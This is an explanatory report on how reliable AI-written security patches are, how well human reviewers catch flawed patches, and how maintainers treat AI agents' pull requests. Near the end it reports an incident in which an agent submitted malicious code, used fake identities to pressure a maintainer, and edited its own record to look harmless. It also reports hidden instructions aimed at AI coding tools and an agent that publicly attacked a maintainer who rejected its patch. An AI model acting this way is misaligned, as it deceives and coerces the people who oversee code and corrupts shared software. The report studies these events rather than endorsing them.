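In the first and largest group, the patches fixed the security flaw but changed other behaviour that the project's tests did not cover. These changes don't help an attacker, but they may harm users. Zhang and colleagues describe a patch to an image library that stopped the crash but got the colours at the edges of the picture wrong, because converting each pixel's colour depends on its neighbours. Another patch stopped a malicious archive from writing files outside its own folder, but it also rewrote the links inside harmless archives.

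The Wireshark and Log4j mistakes are different because the code may look reasonable to someone who does not know the project. A length check is normally a good thing in a patch, but the reviewer has to know that this length comes from the attacker.

All 145 wrong patches also came from only 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities, so the 20% error rate does not apply equally to every patch. In the 2025 runs, agents did well on textbook flaws such as a missing boundary check, where the crash report points to the mistake, but badly when the cause was far from the crash. For programs stuck in an infinite loop, a common wrong patch put a fixed limit on the number of repetitions and left the faulty loop in place. No contest system or test agent correctly patched any of four such loops that year. It would help a reviewer to know in advance which sort of bug a patch deals with, but the reviewer often has to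 find the cause first to tell.

### Why another study found only 26% clean fixes

Mierczuk and colleagues published a much bleaker result in August 2026. They worked at Off-by-1 Labs, a research unit of the password-manager company 1Password, and named their study FLAWED, for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". They had expected the models to succeed more than 67% of the time. According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the outcomes were:

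- 26.0% of the patches fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else that mattered.
- 20.1% fixed it but altered unrelated behaviour, for instance by rejecting valid input along with the malicious kind.
- 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or did both.

Most of the failed patches left the original flaw exploitable. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* breaks down the last group: 49.3% of all patches left the flaw exploitable, 2.3% fixed it but introduced another, and 2.2% left it exploitable and also introduced another. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gives an overall success rate of 47%, which roughly matches the total for the first two groups.

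Even some of the successful patches were fragile. Spring AI, a Java toolkit for building AI applications, had passed user input to a component that could run it as code. Both models often disabled certain characters in the input before it reached that component. An attacker may find a way to write the same attack without those characters, so a sound fix replaces the component with a restricted one. More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability had a weakness of this kind, and 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* reports that 17% of all patches fixed the flaw robustly.

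FLAWED's 26% and Team Atlanta's 80% are not directly comparable, because FLAWED's figure covers every patch evaluated and Team Atlanta's covers only patches that had already passed the automated checks. A closer match for FLAWED's 26% is the 71% of vulnerabilities (45 of 63) that the best agents patched correctly. The gap is still wide, and the choice of bugs probably explains much of it. Team Atlanta's set covers a broad range of projects and includes many easy cases. Off-by-1 Labs picked six recent vulnerabilities whose complete fixes needed changes in several files, functions or code paths. One was Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that lets an ordinary user take full control of the machine, and another was a use-after-free in Chrome.

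Six bugs are also a small sample. The researchers used two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with nine prompts for each vulnerability and three technical set-ups. They ran each combination 20 times, which produced 6,480 patches, then removed 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have searched for the real fix, leaving 6,080. The repeated runs show how reliably a model handles those six bugs, but they provide little evidence about other bugs, and the success rate varied a great deal among the six.

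The researchers deliberately put misleading guidance in some prompts because maintainers sometimes receive reports that misidentify the cause. The clean-fix rate was 31% with correct information and fell to 15% when the prompt gave a wrong cause or suggested a wrong fix. Team Atlanta's agents had no guidance, only the code, the crashing input, the log, and error messages from any failed attempt. 1Password adds that readers of the study thought its constraints, such as cost limits and default tool settings, might have held the models back.

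The studies differ most in how patches were scored. Humans graded Team Atlanta's patches. In FLAWED, the two models under test graded their own patches and each other's, and their grades matched the researchers' own judgement only 65.9% of the time. These details are in the paper but not in the company's summary, and flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) emphasizes them. The post is a polemic, and its charge of deliberate deceit goes well beyond its evidence, but its technical points are worth taking seriously because it cites the relevant sections of the paper.

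One of them concerns Copy Fail, where the kernel maintainers' first fix contained an off-by-one error that they corrected in the next change. The graders' model answer was that first fix. Of 783 patches, 248 contained the same error, and the graders noticed it in only 24. In the Chrome case, around 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the flaw to another part of the code instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of those as clean.

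Both mistakes make the models look better than they were. If the graders scored all 224 of the overlooked Copy Fail patches as clean fixes, correcting that error alone would lower the clean-fix rate from 26% to about 22%. It would also raise the share of patches that introduce a new flaw from 4.5% to about 8%, if the off-by-one counts as a vulnerability. The critic is right that the 26% is unreliable, but the known errors give little reason to think the real figure is higher.

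Sources also disagree on the fix rate with correct guidance. flyingpenguin quotes 65.0% and 1Password gives 31%, though both give about 15% with wrong guidance. The difference is unexplained. The higher figure may cover a different set of prompts or include some fixes that changed behaviour. On either figure, a wrong explanation of the bug at least halves the chance of a good patch compared with a correct one. Triage errors therefore matter, because a mistaken report can lead the agent to write a mistaken fix.

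### Stricter checks and newer models

In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of Maryland tested somewhat newer models with much stricter checks. They used 213 tasks based on past vulnerabilities in 32 C and C++ projects. They moved each flaw into a later version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that a memorised fix would no longer work. This precaution was sensible because, on an older benchmark of public bugs, an average of 25% of the agents' patches were almost identical to the developers' original fixes.

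They also chose only flaws whose cause lies outside the crash stack, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed. Agents tend to work from that list. On the older benchmark, 81% of one leading agent's patches changed a function on the list. When the developers' own fix was outside the list, 64% of the agent's patches still changed a function on it.

For example, mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, had a bug in how it handled function calls with many arguments. mruby compiles a program into simple instructions and then runs them on a virtual machine. If a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler is supposed to pack them into an array. In one situation, the compiler used the wrong cut-off and did not pack 15 arguments. The virtual machine then treated the first argument as an array and read memory it should not have.

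The developers corrected the cut-off in the compiler. The agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, where the crash occurred, to see whether the first argument was an array. This stopped that crash, but other parts of the virtual machine still read arguments without such a check. And if the first loose argument happened to be an array, the program kept running without an error, using the wrong data.

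To catch patches like this, Shen and colleagues used fuzzing to generate more inputs that trigger the same flaw, typically more than 30 per task. They also ran the project's tests and checked whether the program's output on harmless inputs matched that of a correctly patched copy. The best of the 11 agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of the tasks but passed all the checks in only 59.2%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.7% and 56.8%. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the best agent's score only to 61.5%.

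Codex wrote 207 patches that stopped the crash, but 81 of them (39%) failed a stricter check. About half of the 81 added a narrow check next to the crash, which other inputs could get around. Some patches were cruder. Buttercup, the system Trail of Bits built for the AI Cyber Challenge, dealt with an overflow in a network-analysis library by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

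Team Atlanta's 20% covers patches that had also passed the project's tests, so it isn't directly comparable with the 39%. But the paper has enough data to calculate a closer figure. Without the comparison of outputs, 144 of the Codex patches would have passed, made up of the 126 that passed everything and 18 that failed only that comparison. The researchers read those 18 and found that none properly fixed the flaw. They also found that nine of the 126 (7.1%) left part of the cause in place. That makes 27 wrong patches out of 144, or 19%.

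PatchBench's error rate agrees with Team Atlanta's partly by luck. PatchBench's bugs were harder, which should raise the error rate, but its patches had survived many more attack inputs, which should lower it. *ContraFix* (2026), which presents another AI patching system, reports a smaller audit, a manual review of 184 of the system's patches that had passed a benchmark requiring only that they stop a crash. The reviewers judged 107 correct and the other 42% wrong, mostly because they were incomplete or worked only against the one proof of concept. This is consistent with the higher figure for patches checked only in that way. For the better agents of 2026, a fair working estimate is that about 40% of patches are wrong if they are known only to stop the crash, and about 20% if they also pass the project's tests.

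All the models in these studies are now out of date, so the current error rate is probably lower. Team Atlanta's models date from February 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than the GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 in PatchBench. Within PatchBench, using the same framework, GPT-5 solved 42.3% of the tasks and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.2%, although both stopped nearly every crash. In Team Atlanta's results, too, newer models wrote about as many plausible patches as older ones, but more of them were correct. How far the latest models have narrowed the gap between plausible and correct patches will be unknown until somebody runs them through similar checks.

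### A kernel maintainer tries it himself

Benchmarks don't measure whether a maintainer would accept a patch. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior Linux kernel maintainers, described his own trial of an AI model in a March 2026 interview with The Register, *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs*. He said he gave the model "a really stupid prompt" and got back 60 problems, each with a fix. About a third of the patches were wrong, though they "still pointed out a relatively real problem". The rest were right but needed cleaning up, better descriptions and work to fit them into the kernel.

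So he had roughly 20 wrong patches and 40 right ones, and the right ones were still not ready to merge. He did not name the model or say whether the patches had passed any tests. This was one person's informal trial, but the one-third error rate is within the range that Team Atlanta found, and he judged the patches as someone who decides what goes into the kernel.

He was no more optimistic in August. Linux Pro Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches* quotes him as saying that language models are good at finding suspected security issues in the kernel, but at least a third of their results are "flat out wrong or harmful". Those results may include false reports as well as bad patches, so this figure is not a second measurement of the same thing.

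### Do people do any better?

People have written some terrible security patches. When members of a security mailing list discussed attaching AI-written fixes to bug reports, May (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, reminded them of one from 2006. A developer at Debian, which produces a widely used version of Linux, wanted to silence warnings from a memory-checking tool and made a tiny change to the encryption library OpenSSL. The change looked harmless and stopped the warnings, but it removed code that supplied nearly all the randomness for new encryption keys. For almost two years, Debian systems generated keys that an attacker could guess.

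The standard figures on human error predate AI-written patches. Yin and colleagues (2011), in *How do fixes become bugs?*, examined fixes for bugs in released versions of Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. Depending on the system, at least 15% to 24% of the fixes they sampled were wrong. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, 39% were wrong. The sample included bugs of all kinds, not only vulnerabilities.

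In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) examined more than 4,000 vulnerability fixes from 682 open-source projects. About 7% did not completely fix the vulnerability and nearly 5% caused another problem, so about 12% were faulty if few patches did both.

People have a lower measured error rate than AI on security patches, and about the same rate as the best agents on bugs in general. Two differences between the studies make people look better in this comparison than they are. First, the human figures cover patches that a project had already accepted, usually after review, while the AI figures cover drafts that no reviewer had seen. The human figures therefore leave out bad patches that authors withdrew or colleagues sent back. Second, the human studies relied largely on somebody noticing a mistake later, while Team Atlanta's reviewers looked for mistakes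 in every patch.

Human-written fixes can also be wrong. Shen and colleagues checked the developers' original fix for each of their tasks by hand and discarded some tasks because the fix did not remove the cause of the vulnerability. In the FLAWED study, the kernel maintainers' first repair of Copy Fail had the same off-by-one error as 248 of the AI patches. flyingpenguin mentions another case from the same paper, in which the maintainers of the web server freenginx replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, which allowed a client to crash the server. These two mistakes are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a maintainer's fix is not a perfect standard for grading an AI-written one.

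None of these studies tested people and agents on the same bugs under the same conditions, so they don't show which write better patches. The best agents may already be about as good as a typical developer on straightforward flaws. They are probably still worse than a project's maintainers on flaws whose cause is far from the crash, or whose fix depends on knowing what the project treats as trusted. But maintainers don't write every patch. Yin and colleagues found that 27% of the faulty fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files they were fixing. An agent new to a project is in much the same position, but it can produce 60 patches at once.

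If a project accepts ten times as many patches as before and the share of bad ones stays the same, its users get ten times as many bad patches. The share will stay the same only if reviewers catch enough of the extra errors. Suppose an agent writes 100 plausible patches and 20 are wrong. To bring the share of bad patches among those accepted down to Li and Paxson's 12%, reviewers would have to reject about nine of the 20 while accepting all 80 good ones. With the weakest agent in Team Atlanta's test, they would have to reject about 32 of the 40 wrong patches in every 100.

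## Do reviewers miss more when they have more to review?

Reviewers probably miss more when they have more to review, but the evidence on workload is weak. Experiments show that reviewers miss many vulnerabilities even when reviewing a single change without time pressure. Studies of workload mostly compare reviews from ordinary development, where the busiest reviewers may also get the hardest changes.

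### With one change and no hurry

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of new Java code for managing employees' holidays. The instructions did not mention security, and 105 of the reviewers had at least three years of professional experience. For 80 reviewers, the code contained an SQL injection, a mistake in which a program pastes a user's input into a database command. The other 66 reviewed a version that never checked whether a number from the user was negative, which users could exploit.

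After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Twenty more people found it, but 60 never did. In eight answers, people who had missed the negative number explained that they had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) then tested whether it helps to tell reviewers in advance to look for security problems. They gave 150 people 160 lines of code for registering users on a website and asked them to assume that it compiled and passed all its tests, which is roughly the position of anyone reviewing a plausible patch. The code had two flaws. It wrote users' email addresses and unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break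 quickly.

| Flaw | What reviewers knew | Found it |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Nothing about security | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| SQL injection | After the warning, both looks combined | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Negative number | Nothing about security | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Negative number | After the warning, both looks combined | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Password in log | Nothing about security | 1 of 33 (3%) |
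| Password in log | Told to look for security flaws | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| MD5 | Nothing about security | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| MD5 | Told to look for security flaws | 25 of 41 (61%) |

Another 76 people in the 2022 experiment got both the security instruction and a checklist. The checklist made no significant difference, even when it had only seven questions, all relevant to the code they were reviewing. Across all the instructed groups, reviewers found 54% of the flaws they could have found, compared with 12% for those with no instruction. The paper's figure of "eight times more likely" is a ratio of odds; the instructed reviewers' detection rate was between four and five times as high.

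Reviewers who weren't given the instruction often said they had focused on something else, such as readability. Three said finding the MD5 problem was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed somebody would assess security separately. AI patching systems could encourage that assumption, because a maintainer may receive a patch that a critic agent, a test suite and perhaps an outside engineer have already checked.

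Someone reviewing a security patch knows that security is at stake, so the figures for instructed reviewers are the better guide. A maintainer might still find more flaws than those figures suggest. The researchers wrote new code so that no participant would know it, and the participants were volunteers with no stake in the result. Of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment, 165 finished it. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

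The figures could also be too high, because many programmers recognise SQL injection and the use of MD5 on sight. The negative-number bug is more like the mistakes in AI-written patches. As with the faulty length checks for Wireshark, the code looks fine until the reviewer asks what an attacker could send. Two-thirds of the reviewers missed the negative-number bug even after a warning.

Reviewers still miss vulnerabilities when they are paid to concentrate on security. When researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none of them found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist. If patch review works the same way, the reviewers who catch the most bad patches will also reject more good ones.

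### Flaws that need more than the changed lines

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, looked at real reviews in Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's ChromeOS. They compared 516 reviews in which somebody caught a security flaw with 374 in which the reviewers approved one. (These numbers do not give a detection rate, because the researchers collected the two groups separately.)

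Reviewers tended to catch flaws visible in a few lines, such as a call to an unsafe function or a wrong buffer size, and to miss flaws that required running the code or understanding a lot of the code around it. One of the hard categories was resource lifetime, meaning how long the program keeps something in memory before releasing it. The deleted-image flaw in the Chrome example is a lifetime error, so a faulty fix for it would be the kind of flaw reviewers often miss.

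Changes that touched more directories were also more likely to pass review with a flaw. This matters for fixes that have to change several parts of a program, as in the FLAWED study. But reviewers were more likely to catch a new vulnerability if the change was a bug fix. Perhaps they read fixes more suspiciously, or fixes are smaller and have a clearer purpose.

The study also has two results on workload, both hard to interpret. Reviews that took longer were more likely to have caught the flaw. Patient reviewers may catch more, but it could equally be that finding a flaw makes a review longer, since the author then has to fix the code and send it back. Developers who had done more reviews in total were more likely to miss a vulnerability, perhaps because they were overworked or received the most difficult changes.

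### Size and speed at Cisco

Programmers often hear that they should review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, no faster than about 500 lines an hour, and for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. These limits come from a study of 50 developers at Cisco over ten months ending in 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises the results, which cover 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. Smart Bear, which analysed the data, sold the review software Cisco was using.

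Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines, the main measure, when a change had more than 200 lines or when they read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. According to the summary, a reviewer who goes through more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

Conley, a software developer who read the full chapter with some suspicion of its sales pitch, points out in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that the chapter's defect figures come from 300 randomly chosen reviews, not all 2,500, because the database records were not reliable enough. Reviewers found no defects in 61% of the 300. When they read faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

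However, nobody at Cisco assigned reviewers a speed, and people probably go faster through simple code, which has fewer defects to find. Size has the same problem, since a very large change may contain a lot of routine material. The study therefore doesn't show that making the same person read the same code twice as fast would halve the defects they find, although you might infer that from its numbers. Reviewers found defects at a fairly steady rate of around 15 an hour, which is 50 per thousand lines at 300 lines an hour and 25 at 600.

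Even if the limits are right, they were meant for single changes, and many security fixes are well below 200 lines. With AI-written patches, the problem is more likely to be a large number of small ones. Suppose a maintainer receives 40 patches of 34 lines each, the median size of a change at Mozilla in the study described next. Reading all of them at 400 lines an hour would take almost three and a half hours, more than twice the recommended maximum for one sitting. The Cisco study also advises spending at least five minutes on any change, even a single line, which adds up to a similar total for 40 patches. Neither figure includes tracing the cause of a crash, which is often the hard part of reviewing a security patch.

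### Queues at Mozilla

The most direct evidence on queues comes from *Investigating Code Review Quality*, in which Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues studied 28,127 reviews of changes that went into Mozilla's code in 2013. They traced later bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the faulty lines, and counted a review as missing a bug if the reviewer approved one of those changes. By this measure, 54% of reviews missed a bug.

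That figure probably overestimates real mistakes. Mozilla's tracker recorded bugs and requests for new features the same way, so the researchers had to treat them all as bugs. If a developer later rewrote a line to add a feature, the original reviewer could be counted as having missed a bug. Ordinary bugs are also much more common than vulnerabilities.

Reviewers with more requests waiting were more likely to miss a bug, and this was true in Mozilla's code as a whole and in each of the three modules that the researchers examined separately. The paper gives only the coefficients of its statistical model, but they are enough to estimate the size of the effect, assuming the usual natural logarithms:

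- A reviewer with ten requests waiting was about four percentage points more likely to miss a bug than one with an empty queue. In Firefox for Android, where the effect was largest, the difference was about 11 points.
- A change of 340 lines was about 23 points more likely to get through with a bug than one of 34 lines.

Longer review queues were associated with worse reviews, but the size of the change mattered much more. Changes to core infrastructure that needed an additional "super review" by a senior developer were 12 to 14 percentage points less likely to pass review with a bug.

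These are all correlations. The model accounts for the size of a change, the number of files and several other factors, but not for how difficult the code was to understand. If developers send the hardest changes to the reviewers they trust most, those reviewers will have long queues and more missed bugs, even if the queues don't cause the misses. The model also explains only 12% to 17% of the variation between reviews. Mozilla's more experienced reviewers missed fewer bugs, the opposite of what Paul and colleagues later found for vulnerabilities in Chromium OS.

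### A well-known result that did not hold up

If overloaded reviewers approve code without reading it carefully, the parts of a program that get the most superficial reviews should have more defects after release. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* on three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and the imaging toolkits VTK and ITK. They counted the reviewed changes to each component and looked at how seriously the reviewers had taken part.

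Components with a larger share of reviewed changes had fewer defects, though the result was statistically significant in only two of the four releases studied. Participation in reviews seemed to matter more. In all three releases with enough data, components had more defects if many of their changes went in without any discussion. In one release of Qt, the model predicted five extra defects in a component where authors had approved their own changes at least 84% of the time.

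The measure closest to overload was the share of "hasty" reviews, defined as those faster than 200 lines an hour. Components with a higher share had significantly more defects in only one of the three releases. The researchers could see only when a review began and ended, so they could not tell if a reviewer had left a patch for a week and then approved it in a minute.

Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?*, repeated the analysis on the original Qt data, which they obtained from McIntosh, and also applied it to Chrome. The effects of the review measures changed from release to release and depended heavily on which other variables the model included. Models without review measures fitted the data as well or better. The strongest predictors of defects were a component's size, its past defects, and who had written it.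 After discussing the new results with them, McIntosh thought that review measures were unlikely to explain more than these traditional measures.

Their further analysis suggests why the original result looked convincing. Changes without discussion were more common in files that had already had many defects, and such files usually go on to have more. Superficial review may therefore be as much a sign of neglected code as a cause of its bugs.

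This doesn't mean that review is useless, because there was hardly any unreviewed code to compare with. Developers had reviewed over 98% of the changes in the first Qt release, and Chrome requires a review of every change. But the study is poor support for the claim that rushed review lets defects through.

In their 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues also asked participants how long they had been interrupted. Participants with longer interruptions were less likely to find the password in the log, and those who spent longer on the review were more likely to find it. Neither factor was significantly associated with finding the MD5 problem. This would make sense if reviewers either recognise MD5 at a glance or miss it, but have to follow the data through the program to find the logged password. The researchers did not decide who would be interrupted, so these results are also correlational.

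To settle the question, researchers would have to give reviewers the same patches and randomly vary how many other patches were waiting. None of these studies did that, and none asked people to judge security patches. The experiments used new features with planted flaws, and the field studies covered changes of every kind.

### How much would tired reviewers matter?

The experiments do at least allow a rough calculation. Let *w* be the share of an agent's plausible patches that are wrong, which was 20% for the best agents in Team Atlanta's test and 40% for the weakest. If reviewers accept every good patch and catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted patches that are wrong is *w*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *wc*).

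| Share of bad patches that reviewers catch | Wrong patches among those accepted, best agents | Wrong patches among those accepted, weakest agents |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (no security instruction) | 18% | 37% |
| 32% (negative number, after a warning) | 15% | 31% |
| 54% (told to look for security flaws) | 10% | 23% |
| 81% (SQL injection, after a warning) | 5% | 11% |

The catch rates are borrowed from people looking for planted flaws in new code, so the results are only illustrative.

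Overload has a limited effect on the share of accepted patches that are bad, because even a reviewer who approves everything only raises it to the share the agent writes. The number of bad patches accepted can grow much more. Suppose a project reviews 100 patches a month from one of the best agents and catches 54% of the bad ones. It will accept about nine bad patches. If the number of patches rises to 1,000 and tired reviewers catch only 32% of the bad ones, it will accept 136. Ten times as many patches would then lead to about 15 times as many bad ones being accepted.

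### When a patch comes with a good explanation

AI-written patches usually come with an explanation, often a long and confident one. In the Cisco study, which is old but relevant here, the code's author had added notes to guide the reviewer in about 15% of the reviews. Reviewers found far fewer defects in these changes, and often none.

AgileConnection's summary gives two possible reasons. Authors may have noticed and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have made reviewers less critical, so that they checked only whether the code did what the author said, not whether it should. Smart Bear's analysts read 300 of these reviews and decided in favour of the first, because reviewers often argued with the notes or raised questions about other parts of the code.

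Conley was not persuaded. In his experience, a reviewer who is guided through a change is less inclined to disagree with it. He wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the lines the author had explained, but the study does not report this.

The optimistic reason is also less convincing for a language model than for a person. A person who explains a change line by line has to go back over the work. A model can write a fluent explanation of a wrong patch with very little computation, so the explanation is poor evidence that the patch has been checked. Some systems do check their patches, such as Chrome's, in which a critic agent can send a patch back for revision, but a reviewer can't tell from the quality of the prose whether this has happened.

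People wrote the code in all of these studies, so the results do not show whether reviewers trust an AI-written patch more or less than a colleague's. Their trust may depend on what they have seen before. A maintainer who has just dealt with several bad AI reports will probably read the next patch with suspicion. One who has approved 30 good patches in a row may not read the 31st very closely, and in that case better agents would make reviewers less careful.

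### People who take advantage of a busy maintainer

So far the bad patches have been honest mistakes. Reviewers also have to stop deliberately harmful ones, and a stream of small fixes that look helpful is a good place to hide them.

In work that became public in 2021, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send Linux kernel maintainers small patches that seemed to fix minor problems but were meant to introduce vulnerabilities. They called these "hypocrite commits". The researchers said they had made sure nobody merged the bad code, but the maintainers objected to being experimented on without their consent, and Kroah-Hartman barred the university from contributing.

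The attack on xz, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, took much longer. For more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project useful patches. Other accounts, probably controlled by the same people, complained that its only maintainer was too slow and urged him to share control. He had already said publicly that he had limited time and energy for the project. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer, and early in 2024 released two versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that used them. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it after noticing that remote logins had slowed slightly.

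More careful reading of pull requests might not have prevented this, because the attacker had become one of the people who approved them. The maintainer's exhaustion mattered differently from the fatigue that the Cisco study tried to measure, because it gave him a good reason to accept help.

AI agents can now try similar tactics. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, then created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity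 to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of harm.

Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. AISI cautions that some tasks were misconfigured, so the agent believed there was no permitted solution, and that the agent may not always have understood that the people were real. This was also a single chain of events under unusual conditions, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

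The incident is a mildly encouraging sign for human review, since an attentive maintainer stopped the attack. But AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance rather than any technical barrier. It does not say how busy the maintainer was. Some of the agent's other attempts targeted AI coding tools with hidden instructions meant to make them run malicious code, so a project that has a model do its reviews can still be attacked in this way.

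Maintainers can also face pressure after they reject a patch. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous AI agent whose pull request was rejected by a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. A maintainer who expects that sort of response has one more reason to approve a doubtful patch, or to stop accepting patches from strangers.

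## What do maintainers do with AI-written security patches?

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers merged 54% of the vulnerability fixes that AI coding agents submitted on GitHub, excluding fixes still awaiting a decision. Maintainers made half of these decisions within about three and a half hours.

Most studies of this kind use the same public dataset, AIDev, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. AIDev contains pull requests (PRs) opened through the end of July 2025 by five coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. Researchers usually use a subset of 33,596 PRs from 2,807 of the more popular projects.

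### Mostly hardening, with fixes a minority

Siddiq and colleagues searched the titles and descriptions of these PRs for words such as "vulnerability" and "password", then read the 2,598 matches. They judged 1,293 to be real security work, which is 3.85% of everything the agents submitted. They sorted these by main purpose, counting 14 of them twice:

- 554 added or extended a security feature, such as a login check.
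- 506 fixed a vulnerability.
- 134 changed security settings or compliance files.
- 113 updated a component from another project.

Vulnerability fixes made up 39% of the security work and 1.5% of all the agents' PRs. Much of the other security work was hardening, which makes software more difficult to attack without fixing a particular flaw.

The security PRs also tended to do several things at once. About 74% restructured existing code, 58% involved tests and 54% involved documentation. On average they touched 30 files, twice as many as the agents' other PRs, though a few huge ones probably inflate both averages. Their size is a problem for reviewers because the Mozilla study found that large changes were much more likely to pass review with a bug.

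### Merge rates depend heavily on the agent

| Agent | Security share of its PRs | Security PRs merged | Other PRs merged | Median time to close, security | Median time to close, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.3% | 86.6% | 85.8% | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Cursor | 5.0% | 76.5% | 74.5% | 1.1 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Claude Code | 14.6% | 58.6% | 73.6% | 5.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Devin | 7.6% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 23.8 hours | 7.7 hours |
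| Copilot | 10.0% | 49.6% | 55.5% | 18.3 hours | 12.9 hours |
| All five | 3.85% | 61.5% | 77.3% | 3.9 hours | 7 minutes |

Most of the 16-point gap in merge rates in the bottom row comes from the mix of agents, although Siddiq and colleagues read it as a sign that maintainers are much harder on security PRs. Codex opened about 65% of all the PRs but only about 22% of the security ones, and people merged its work quickly whatever it was about. If the other PRs had come from the five agents in the same proportions as the security PRs, maintainers would have merged about 64% of them, leaving a gap of three or four points.

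In projects that also had security PRs from agents, maintainers merged 79.2% of human-written security PRs and 83.5% of other human-written PRs, a gap about the same size as the one for agents. So there is little sign that being about security hurts an agent's PR more than a person's, although maintainers merge fewer of the agents' PRs of either kind. They seem to take longer over agents' security PRs, since the median time was longer for all five agents.

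Siddiq and colleagues suggest that size could explain the gap. When descriptions had at most 69 words, maintainers merged about 85% of both security PRs and other PRs. When descriptions were longer, they merged 53% of security PRs and 60% of the rest. However, the median description had 42 words for Codex security PRs and 336 for Copilot ones, so the data can't easily separate the effect of size from that of the agent.

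A PR merged after one minute probably received little review. Developers run Codex, Cursor and Claude Code themselves, so the person who merges a change may well be the one who asked for it. For Codex in particular, the merge rate may largely measure how often developers keep their own tool's output, so it is weak evidence of how a maintainer would treat the same patch from a stranger. A single project also supplied 8,913 of the 33,596 PRs.

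Copilot's low merge rate is more surprising because it usually works on an issue that a maintainer has assigned to it, and 81% of its security PRs were linked to an existing issue. Maintainers still turned down half of them. Copilot also wrote about half of the 506 vulnerability fixes, which helps explain why fixes had the lowest merge rate of the four types of security work.

### How much reviewing actually happens

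*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the five agents and found that the share of PRs with review records ranged from 5.4% for Codex to 51.2% for Copilot. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an earlier study by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4% of agents' PRs had no recorded human review. Some PRs without a record may still have been reviewed, since a person can read a change carefully and merge it without leaving a comment.

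Among PRs that people reviewed, Claude Code's waited a median of 12.6 hours for the first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents' PRs. The size of Claude Code's PRs is a likely reason, since they changed a median of 495 lines, while the medians for the other four agents were between 61 and 96. Copilot's PRs received the most reviews, averaging 3.6 from humans and 4.0 from bots. PRs from Codex and Devin typically received one or two quick human reviews.

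Kraishan concludes that review capacity is becoming the bottleneck. That may be true, but the study did not measure how many reviewers each project had or how much other work they had. A PR may wait 12 hours only because the reviewers are asleep.

Other figures from the same dataset do not suggest a large queue in mid-2025. About 13% of the security PRs that Siddiq and colleagues studied were still open when the data ended. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, used different search terms and had a language model check the matches. They found 675 security PRs, of which 15% were open. (Maintainers had merged 62% of those they had decided on, almost the same as in the larger sample.)

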